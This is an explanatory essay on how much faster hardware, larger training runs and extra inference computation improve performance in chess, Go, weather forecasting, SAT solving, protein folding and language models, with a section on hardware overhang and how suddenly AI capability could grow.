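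| Tenfold in 4 years | 12 years | 24 years |
| 49% a year | 17 years | 35 years |
| Tenfold in 10 years | 30 years | 60 years |
| Tenfold in 16 years | 48 years | 96 years |

A slowdown partway through can also make a forecast far too early. If growth continues at tenfold every four years, a thousandfold shortfall closes in 12 years and the job becomes affordable. If growth slows after six years to tenfold every 16 years, the remaining shortfall of about 32-fold takes another 24 years to close, so the job becomes affordable after 30 years.

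In both weather forecasting and oil exploration, people knew the methods before they had computers fast enough to run them. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an estimate that even the earliest numerical weather models would have needed 204,800 people to calculate by hand. Oil companies look for oil by sending shock waves into the ground and working out the structure of the rock from the echoes. In the late 1970s, computers were too slow to do this fully in three dimensions, so geophysicists pieced together two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional modelling became possible in the early 1980s. About 70% of wells succeed with it, compared with 30% to 35% without it.

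### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

Oil companies benefited a lot from faster hardware, but for many problems the computation required grows much faster than the size of the problem.

| How the work grows | Example | What a thousandfold speed-up allows |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the input | Searching a text for a word | 1,000 times as much text |
| With the square of the input | Comparing every pair of items in a list | 32 times as many items |
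| With the cube of the input | Multiplying two square matrices in the ordinary way | 10 times as many rows |
| Sixfold for each extra half-move | Chess, with a good search method | Almost 4 more half-moves |
| Twofold for each extra element | Trying every combination of yes-or-no choices | 10 more choices |

The last two rows differ from the others in how a speed-up changes the size of the problem that can be solved. With a cubic method, a thousandfold speed-up multiplies that size by ten, however large it already was, but with a method whose work doubles for each added element, it only adds ten elements. Someone using the second kind of method who could handle 40 choices can now handle 50, which is still far too few if the problem has 200.

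Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and the computation they need grows with the cube of the resolution, so doubling the resolution takes about eight times as much. Forecasters would like boxes one kilometre wide, with 200 vertical levels and 100 variables, to represent features such as mountain ranges properly. According to Thompson and colleagues, that would take about 2,000 times as much computing power as forecasters had. A forecaster with a fixed budget would wait 19 years for it if the computing power that budget buys grew 49% a year, and 53 years if it grew tenfold every 16 years.

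### How a chess program searches

A chess program scores a position with a formula that mainly adds up the values of the pieces and adjusts for things like the king's safety. The formula is crude, so the program applies it to positions several moves ahead. It then works backwards from those scores to choose a move, assuming that each side will always pick its best move. Programmers measure depth, which is how far ahead the program looks, in half-moves, or plies. One ply is a move by one player.

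A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so a full search multiplies the work by about 35 for every ply. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with much less work. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a score of 3. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that holds the score to 2. It can abandon the second move at once, because the opponent's other replies can only make it worse. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that, at best, this reduces the work to the square root of the full search, so each extra ply multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35.

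Searching one ply deeper takes 6 times as much computation, which requires about 2.6 doublings in speed. If machines double in speed every two years, a program gains one ply about every five years. Later programs search unpromising moves less deeply, at some risk of missing something, which brings the factor below 2. Each doubling in speed then adds at least one ply, so better software more than doubled the number of plies gained from the same improvement in hardware.

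### Deep Blue and the rating curve

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated *x* points above an opponent should score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*x*/400))

of the points on average, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 76% for a lead of 200. Grandmasters need a rating of 2,500, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014.

Chess programs improved slowly for decades. In 1968, David Levy, an International Master, bet two AI pioneers $1,000 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7, with a score of 4.5 to 1.5. He did lose one game, which was the first a master had lost to a computer, according to *Chess and Informatics*.

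Around that time Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had copies of it play each other at different search depths. One extra ply was worth about 200 Elo points, but a later experiment found smaller gains beyond seven plies. By 1990, experts drew opposite conclusions from such experiments. Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had built a rival machine, argued that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The group that later built Deep Blue predicted a rating of 3,400 from a basic search of 14 or 15 plies. Deep Blue performed somewhere between the two forecasts.

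Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 nodes and 480 custom chess chips, which supplied most of its computing power (*IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999)). It examined 200 million positions a second, while its opponent, Garry Kasparov, examined about two (Schaeffer, *A Gamut of Games* (2001)). Deep Blue lost a match to him in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5.

Speed was only part of the reason Deep Blue won. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built the machine, also credit a complex scoring formula, a database of grandmaster games, and search extensions, which follow critical lines deeper than the rest. Deep Blue may have been good enough to win a year earlier, in the match it lost, so the date it overtook the best human player is uncertain. Regan estimated its playing strength from the quality of its moves and got 2,915 for that match and 2,850 for the match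 it won, with a margin of about 200 points either way.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found that programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner to superhuman level. Their ratings rose in almost a straight line for over 30 years while computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, used this to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines at an accelerating pace. If designing machines has similar returns, exponential improvement in the inputs would produce only linear improvement in the results.

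That argument depends heavily on the unit, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 Elo points multiplies the ratio of game points won to lost by ten, so a program that gains a steady number of Elo points each year improves that ratio exponentially. Whether this counts as slow progress depends on what a user wants, since a lead of 400 Elo points is nearly as good as one of 800 for a player who only needs to win.

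### Five fields compared

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside chess. They collected records of performance and computing power for chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding (predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence) and oil exploration. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the improvement associated with ten times as much computing power. They also calculated the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

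The last column of the table comes from a stricter test in the paper's supplement. The test compares the change in performance from one data point to the next with the change in computing power.

| Field | Data points | Gain with ten times the computing | Variation explained | Variation explained, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
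| Temperature forecast, 3 days ahead | 22 | Error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% | 37% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

They conclude that computing power accounts for 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields, including in forecasts up to seven days ahead.

These improvements needed exponentially more computing, and users paid for a good part of it with bigger budgets. Computing power grew 38% a year in chess, 51% in weather prediction, 70% at BP and 95% in Go. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while the American weather agency's computers became many millions of times more powerful. If cutting the error by another third of a degree takes ten times the computing, an agency with a fixed budget can do it every six years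 if computing per dollar grows 49% a year, and every 16 years at the slowest rate in the earlier table.

The evidence that computing power caused the gains in performance is much weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated. Programs also improved over the same decades, and fitting a straight line to two rising trends can attribute to computing power the effects of anything else that rose steadily. A stricter test removes the shared trend, and most of the relationship disappears. In chess, the share of variation explained by computing power falls from 88% to 3%. For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, it falls to 8% or less and is no longer statistically significant. The relationship holds for protein folding, but only four changes remain to compare.

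Thompson and colleagues reply that the stricter test is too demanding, because programmers may need years to fully use a new machine. They rely mainly on experiments within each field. Weather forecasters, for example, let a model run for twice its normal time to see whether a faster computer would improve the forecast, and they use the results to apply for funding. Such experiments are good evidence that more computing helps, but they don't establish how much of the past improvement came from it.

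Some of the data are also sparse. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding had usable figures for computing power. The oil result covers a single company, because the researchers dropped three others that had too little data or implausible figures. They got this result after adjusting for wells becoming harder to find over time.

The gain tends to be smaller when an experiment changes only the computing power. When users of the protein program Rosetta gave it ten times as much computing power, its results on the hardest proteins improved by 3%. That is at most 3 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 6.7 points in the historical data. The rest of the historical gain presumably came from better methods that arrived with the bigger computers.

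### Old programs on new machines

Running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones separates the two causes more directly. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this for the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which asks whether any choice of true or false for a set of variables meets a list of conditions. A set of *n* variables has 2ⁿ combinations, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows.

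Three programs from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 each ran on both a PC from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number of problems solved per program.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old programs | 53 | 80 |
| New programs | 94 | 191 |

New programs on the old computer did slightly better than old programs on the new one, and Fichte and colleagues conclude that software mattered at least as much as hardware. The new computer alone added 27 solved problems and the new programs alone added 41, but the two together added 138. About half of the combined gain therefore required both, and it makes little sense to credit that half to either one.

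One reason is that programmers design for the machines they have. The winner of the 2019 competition solved the most problems on the new computer (195), but on the old computer it solved 77, the fewest of the three new programs. The experiment also somewhat understates how much hardware helps, since it left out programs that use several processor cores and gave every run only as much memory as a PC had around 2002.

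In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) similarly proposed dividing progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Hippke, who had already tested a new chess program at the speeds of old computers, then tested an old program at the speeds of new ones.

- **New program, old speed.** Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, could examine. It still reached Kasparov's level of about 2,850 at the speed of a desktop PC from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory.
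- **Old program, new speed.** Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, on a modern processor against Stockfish 13. In 1,911 games Rebel managed 18 draws and no wins. Its estimated rating rose from 2,415 on a 1994 PC to 2,689, while Stockfish 13 stood at 3,630.

Hippke concludes from the Rebel test that hardware explains 23% of the progress over 25 years, or 274 of 1,215 points, and software the remaining 77%. But the split depends heavily on which is upgraded first. Replacing Rebel with Stockfish 8 on a 1994 PC adds about 435 points, or 36% of the total, which leaves 64% for the step to a modern computer. As with SAT, a large part of the gain, roughly 500 points, requires both better software and faster hardware. These figures are approximate because they combine different rating lists and versions of Stockfish.

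Between 2013 and 2021, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, and the extra speed alone closed half of the rating gap between the old and new versions. Over longer periods, faster hardware closes a smaller share of the gap, because once a program searches deeply, each doubling of speed adds fewer rating points than the last.

Rebel gained 274 points from about 200 times as much computing, or roughly 120 points for each tenfold increase. That is half the 242 points per tenfold increase in the five-field study. The 2013 version of Stockfish gained about 210, also less than in the study. So the historical gain per tenfold increase in chess probably includes a fair amount of software progress.

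Even the tests of new programs at old speeds give software too much credit, because developers needed fast computers to write those programs. They set the weights in modern scoring formulas by running huge numbers of test games. Modern programs can also look up perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces in 140 terabytes of tables computed on a supercomputer. A programmer in 1994 with Stockfish's ideas but only the computers of the day could not have tuned them nearly as well. Fast hardware probably did account for half or more of the progress in chess, in the sense that this progress would not have happened without it, but speed alone would have improved the old programs much less.

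### Hardware overhang

The 1994 PC already had enough computing power to play chess at the world champion's level, but nobody had yet written a program that could do it on that machine. A hardware overhang is the computing power available beyond what a new algorithm needs. Hippke puts the largest overhang in chess at two to three orders of magnitude, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

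Overhang influences how suddenly AI could have large effects. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) presents an argument he developed with the researcher Carl Shulman that the suddenness depends on whether hardware or software is the last obstacle to human-level AI.

If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level system appears as soon as some project can afford a big enough computer. The system takes up nearly the whole machine, so its owners can't run many copies, and its influence grows only as fast as they can get more hardware. If software is the last obstacle, computers become fast enough years before anyone finds the right algorithm. The system's owners can then immediately run many copies of it, or run it much faster than a human thinks. Sandberg concludes that an early software breakthrough would probably lead to gradual change and a late one to sudden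 change.

The size of the overhang depends on how fast hardware improves before the algorithm arrives. If the algorithm arrives ten years after an affordable computer could first have run it, the same budget will run about 54 copies if hardware improves 49% a year, 316 if it improves tenfold every four years, and four if it improves tenfold every 16 years. Slower hardware progress therefore delays AI if hardware is the bottleneck, but makes AI's arrival less abrupt if the bottleneck is software. Sandberg mentions deliberately slowing Moore's law as a precaution, but doubts that anyone would want to.

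The weak point in the hardware overhang argument is its assumption that the algorithm arrives more or less complete. In chess, programmers found hundreds of small improvements over decades. Each one made existing computers more useful, but none raised ratings by anything like as much as ten years of hardware progress. Developers also tend to build the first version of something for the largest machine they can get, and make it efficient afterwards. Even a late breakthrough would then be limited by hardware at first, and the overhang would grow gradually as the software improved.

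Old computers may also have the wrong kind of chip. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network (the kind of adjustable model behind today's AI), needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a slow PC. If an AI system needs chips with a lot of fast memory, the world's stock of ordinary processors adds little to the overhang.

An overhang can arise without a sudden discovery, because AI models need far more computation to train than to run. A developer that has just finished training a model already has enough hardware to run many copies of it. The computation used to train Reflection's Beam model, for example, would be enough to generate about 70 trillion tokens with it. This is true even if hardware is the last obstacle, so the scenario Sandberg described as gradual looks less gradual than he suggested.

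### When speed was not enough

The crossing-time calculation assumes that a known algorithm would do the job if it ran fast enough. For some methods, no plausible speed is enough. Fichte and colleagues also tested a SAT program based on a method from the early 1960s. It solved six problems on the 1999 computer and four on the 2019 one, so it gained nothing from 20 years of faster hardware. Grasp, a program from 1996, went from 73 problems solved to 76. The newest programs solved roughly twice as many problems on the 2019 computer as on the 1999 one.

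Protein folding is similar. If a program like Rosetta gains 3 points for every tenfold increase in computing, it would need ten billion times as much computing to gain 30 points. Even if computing grew tenfold every four years, that would take 40 years. The big improvement came instead from a new method, the neural networks in DeepMind's AlphaFold.

Go is the clearest example of a new method succeeding where speed had failed. After each player has made one move, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Early in a Go game, even a perfect alpha-beta search would need about 19 times as much work for each additional ply, so searching one ply deeper in the same time would take more than four doublings in speed. Programmers also had no good way to score a position, because the stones are all identical and counting them is a poor guide to who is winning. In 1997, a few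 months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go.

Two new methods shortened the wait to less than twenty years. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays many partly random games from the current position to the end and favours the moves that win most often. This removed the need for a scoring formula, and programs soon reached a good amateur standard on a small board. One of them, MoGo, ran on supercomputers in 2008 but still could not beat professionals on the full board without a handicap. DeepMind's AlphaGo then added neural networks trained to suggest moves and judge positions. It beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016.

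AlphaGo also used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, by Thompson and colleagues' rough estimate, but speed alone doesn't seem to explain its success. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that KataGo, a later program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while examining only one continuation per move. The older programs can't match that even on large clusters. The commenter still credits new hardware for the change, because training networks of this size was impractical on ordinary processors.

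## What more computation buys from a trained AI model

Programs that learn, such as AlphaGo, can use extra computation both during and after training. Developers can train a larger model on more text. Users can then let the model reason for longer, have it try a problem many times, run it faster, or run more copies of it. All of these can help, but each further gain of the same size usually takes more computation than the last, and some tasks hardly benefit. Better chips also increase the total amount of text a model can produce by much more than they speed up any single answer.

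### Larger training runs

A language model's loss measures how well it predicts text. To calculate it, developers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

Loss falls in a regular way as training grows. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, credits Hestness and colleagues with bringing this to wide attention in 2017, when they found that performance followed a power law in the amount of training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues then added the size of the model, and in 2020 Kaplan and colleagues added training compute. Many developers now use a version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law:

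loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers find the other constants by training many models of different sizes.

Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers get the lowest loss by increasing *N* and *D* at about the same rate. With ten times as much computation, a developer would therefore use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. Published estimates of both exponents are around 0.3, so each of the last two terms shrinks to 3.2^(−0.3), or 71%, of its old value. A tenfold increase in training compute therefore removes 29% of the loss above the floor, and halving that part takes about a hundredfold increase. If price-performance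 grew 49% a year, a developer with a fixed budget would wait more than 11 years for a hundredfold increase.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this relationship is a pattern observed within a family of similar experiments, not a law of physics. Loss is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day, allow a more direct comparison. The larger model took nine times as much computation to train. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that it scored higher on every benchmark examined, however many tokens the two models used to answer.

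### Longer reasoning on one problem

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so it can use more computation on a problem only by writing more tokens. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them break a problem into parts and correct mistakes. According to Ruiloba Portilla, this raised scores on some science and mathematics tests as much as training with ten times the compute would have. But users pay for the extra text. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), reasoning models gave answers 7 to 15 times as long as ordinary models of the same size did.

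*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such gains continue. Most of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual and let them submit any number of answers. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the largest token budget that testers typically use.

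| Test | Typical budget, tokens | Raised to | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
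| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on FrontierMath rose the most for a given increase in tokens, although the figure is uncertain by 11 points either way and the test had only 12 problems. A similar gain on Humanity's Last Exam required 78 times as many tokens, and scores on HealthBench hardly improved with 625 times as many.

The small gains on software tasks are a little misleading, because testers already allow large token budgets for them. When AISI raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, results on software engineering tasks improved by about 25%. In its hacking tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. Longer attacks can use even more computation. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested models on simulated attacks, including one of 32 steps against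 a company's network. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

Most curves of score against computation flatten eventually. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long office tasks on a computer, the number of tokens needed to gain one more point rises roughly tenfold as models approach their best scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which ranks models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, describes the typical curve as levelling off with longer reasoning.

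How a model uses computation can matter more than how much it uses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with software that let it carry forward only its own notes. With software that also preserved its earlier reasoning, and at a lower reasoning setting, it scored 99.9% for $19,000.

### More attempts at the same problem

If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

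1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten attempts give it a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give it over 99%. But this only helps if someone can tell which attempts succeeded, because only about five of the hundred answers will be right.

Reliable checking made a large difference in the AISI experiments. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the smaller gain is more than a user would ordinarily get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any submission was correct, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't reliably pick out the correct one.

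Mathematics is unusually suited to repeated attempts, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to test models on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom chose problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

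Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. The table includes every successful attempt.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
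| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Retries made no difference on problems 74 and 126, which Astra solved every time, but they probably mattered for 548 and 571. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving each of those on a single attempt, three attempts would raise that to about 70%. Problem 1 mainly needed a larger budget. Astra first solved it in the main run, which had accidentally allowed more than $300 per problem, so the solution didn't count towards the official score.

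Extra spending did not help on most of the other problems. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of them, including the main run, and failed every time. Its average chance of success per attempt was therefore probably below 2%, since at 2% it would have had a 97% chance of solving at least one.

The main run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost roughly $67,000 each. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating the extra attempts as a benchmark result, because budgets and software varied. Some of the money paid for solving the same problems again, so a more careful search might have cost less.

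Some of the other problems were soon solved. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from a better model and how much from more computation, because AI companies have disclosed little about how they got their best mathematical results.

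### Trading training for search

Developers can reach the same performance with a heavily trained model that answers quickly or a less trained one that works longer on each problem. Jones measured this trade-off in Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes by having each one play against itself, then varied how many positions they could examine before each move.

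Ten times as much training compute added 500 Elo points over most of the range. It also let the program cut its search by a factor of about 15 with no loss of strength, until it was examining only one position. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position.

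Whether more training or more search takes less total computation depends on how much people will use the model. The developer trains the model once, but search takes extra computation on every use. At Jones's exchange rate, ten times as much training reduces the total only if the original model would have used at least about ten times as much computation over its lifetime as it took to train.

Ruiloba Portilla found a similar trade-off between training and inference computation for language models. To reach 70% on GPQA-diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. That is a difference of about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although Ruiloba Portilla reports 1.4.

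The resemblance to Hex is partly a coincidence that comes from counting tokens instead of operations. A model trained with ten times as much computation usually has more parameters, so it needs more operations per token. If it has 3.2 times as many parameters, the smaller model uses only about 4.5 times as many operations for its 14 times as many tokens. The comparison also mixes models from different companies and dates, so training compute may not explain the whole difference.

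Developers who know that users will retry can also train a smaller model, because a model with half as many parameters can make twice as many attempts for the same computation. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted this trade-off to 106 models and concluded that developers should train a much smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla law implies. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the best sizes for large models are uncertain.

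### More speed and more copies

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) distinguishes two ways better hardware could give an AI system an advantage over people. More serial power lets the system finish each step sooner, and one that works 10% faster than an equally skilled person gains more than an extra month each year. The system can also do more things at once if it has more parallel power. A person needs two or three decades to grow up and train for a job, but anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained model immediately. Extra copies help less when each step depends on the one before.

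Memory limits the speed of a single answer. A chip has to read every parameter the model uses before it can produce the next token, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

where the active parameters are those the model uses for each token. A model with 100 billion of them in four-bit format takes up 50 gigabytes. A chip that reads 8 terabytes per second, like Nvidia's B200, can therefore produce at most 8,000 ÷ 50 = 160 tokens per second. Halving the number of bits per parameter would double the limit.

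*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to phones. A model with 8 billion four-bit parameters can produce about 19 tokens per second from memory that supplies 77 gigabytes per second, and current high-end phones come close to this. Large chips often fall well short of the speed their memory allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that an H100 serving one user reached only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth. Most of the lost time went to the server's CPU sending instructions to the GPU. Some software gets past the memory limit by guessing several tokens with little computation and having the large model check them all in a single read of its parameters.

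Batching raises total output, but the chip still has to read each user's record of the conversation separately. If each record takes 1 gigabyte, the limits for the same chip and model are as follows.

| Users at once | Data read for each step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 GB | 157 | 157 |
| 10 | 60 GB | 133 | 1,333 |
| 100 | 150 GB | 53 | 5,333 |

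With 100 users in a batch, the chip produces 34 times as much text as it does with one, but each person waits three times as long for an answer. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, batching helps less when the batch is small, because different users' tokens use different parameters, so the chip has to read more of the model with each added user.

Operators can speed up one answer by splitting the model across several chips, which read their parts at the same time. Eight chips cut the reading time for the 50-gigabyte model from 6.25 to 0.78 milliseconds per token. But the chips also have to exchange results. If the model has 100 layers with two exchanges in each, and every exchange takes 5 microseconds, the exchanges add 1 millisecond per token. Eight chips then produce about 560 tokens per second instead of 1,280. Sixty-four chips produce only about 910, and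 no number of chips could reach 1,000, because the exchanges alone take 1 millisecond per token.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) says that the delay of each message matters more than how much data the links can carry, because the exchanges are small and frequent. *LIMINAL* (2025) uses a more detailed model to estimate that systems with the high-bandwidth memory of that time level off at about 750 tokens per second per user for Llama-405B (405 billion parameters). Quadrupling the memory bandwidth would make them only about three times as fast.

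Designers can get much more bandwidth by keeping the model in fast memory on the chip itself, as Groq's LPX design does. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains that LPX also plans the work of every clock cycle in advance, so that many chips can pass results along without unpredictable delays. Each chip holds little data, so a large model needs many of them, which makes the extra speed expensive.

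The speed of a single answer therefore grows more slowly than the total amount of text a model can produce. Memory bandwidth per chip has grown about 23% a year, and five more years at that rate would make one chip's answers 2.8 times as fast. Total output also grows with every chip that operators buy. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, which would multiply it by almost 100 over five years. Memory limits would keep the growth in text somewhat below that, but hardware progress and investment would still increase the number of copies of a model that can run at once far more than the speed of each copy.

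### What a finished task costs

At 160 tokens per second, a single stream produces roughly 7,000 words a minute, far faster than any person can write. Finishing a task takes much longer than writing out the answer, because the model also tries approaches that fail, runs programs and checks its work. Astra's two official Erdős solutions took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247.

Including failed attempts, each official solution cost about $10,000. At $60 an hour, that would pay a mathematician for about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. Writing a paper for a high-level journal usually takes longer, and mathematicians had already spent years on many of these problems without solving them. Astra therefore looks cheaper than a mathematician on the few problems it can solve. But the $10,000 covers only the proof, and mathematicians still have to work out what is new in it and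 whether it is useful elsewhere.

In most professional work, a person has to do the checking that Lean did for these proofs. If someone checks every attempt, the average cost is

cost per finished task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose a task takes a professional an hour and costs $60. An AI model attempts it for $5 and succeeds half the time, and the professional needs 20 minutes, or $20, to check each attempt. A finished task then costs ($5 + $20) ÷ 0.5, or $50, which saves only $10. If computation became ten times cheaper, the cost would fall only to $41. Raising the success rate to 80% would lower it to about $31, even if computation got no cheaper.

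Recent models have improved more consistently in reliability than in the number of tokens they need. McFadyen and colleagues examined the tasks each model solved at least twice in independent attempts. Newer models solved them more reliably on five of six benchmarks and used significantly fewer tokens on four. Harder tasks also tend to need more tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a human expert would take, so a week-long task is likely to need many more than an hour-long one.

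### Where more computation adds little

Extra computation has little value when neither the model nor the user can tell a better answer from a worse one. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. People have the same problem in fields with poor feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) contrasts weather forecasters, who quickly learn whether they were right, with intelligence analysts, who may never find out. Some events also depend too much on unknown details for anyone to predict far ahead, and more calculation can't supply the missing observations.

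People have not necessarily reached the limit of what anyone can predict. In a large forecasting tournament that Sotala describes, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as other participants did 100 days ahead. A better method can therefore help a great deal in an uncertain field, although running a poor method for longer may not.

Physical work imposes a different limit. Suppose a research project takes three months of thinking and nine months of laboratory work. If an AI model did the thinking a thousand times faster, the project would still take about nine months, making it only 1.33 times as fast. More copies could run experiments side by side if there were enough laboratories, and better planning might make some experiments unnecessary. But cells still take time to grow and factories take time to build. Sotala made the same point about AIs designing faster computers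 for themselves, which at some stage would have to wait for someone to manufacture the machines.

A model may also lack an ability the task requires. The programming agents tested for *BeyondSWE* (2026) did better with more tokens at first, but their results then levelled off or declined. In many of the longest runs, the agents spent their tokens on repeated exploration and failed repairs. AISI found a similar limit in its 32-step simulated attack. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before the end, while newer models got much further with the same number of tokens.

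More training can make longer reasoning more useful. On SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On some easier tests the smaller model gained as much or more, probably because it already had the abilities those tests required.

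## How much of AI's growth in computing comes from better chips

The computation used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster than the computation a dollar buys, so most of the growth has come from bigger budgets, and roughly a quarter from better chips. If developers stopped increasing their budgets and the length of their training runs, training computation would still grow, at about a quarter of its present pace. Budgets were still rising fast in 2026, and forecasters disagree mainly about how many more years that can last.

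### Splitting up the growth

Training compute can be written as

training compute = money spent × operations per dollar

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown 5-fold a year since 2020 and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. Chip price-performance had grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in price-performance gives 5.2, which roughly matches the 5-fold growth in compute.

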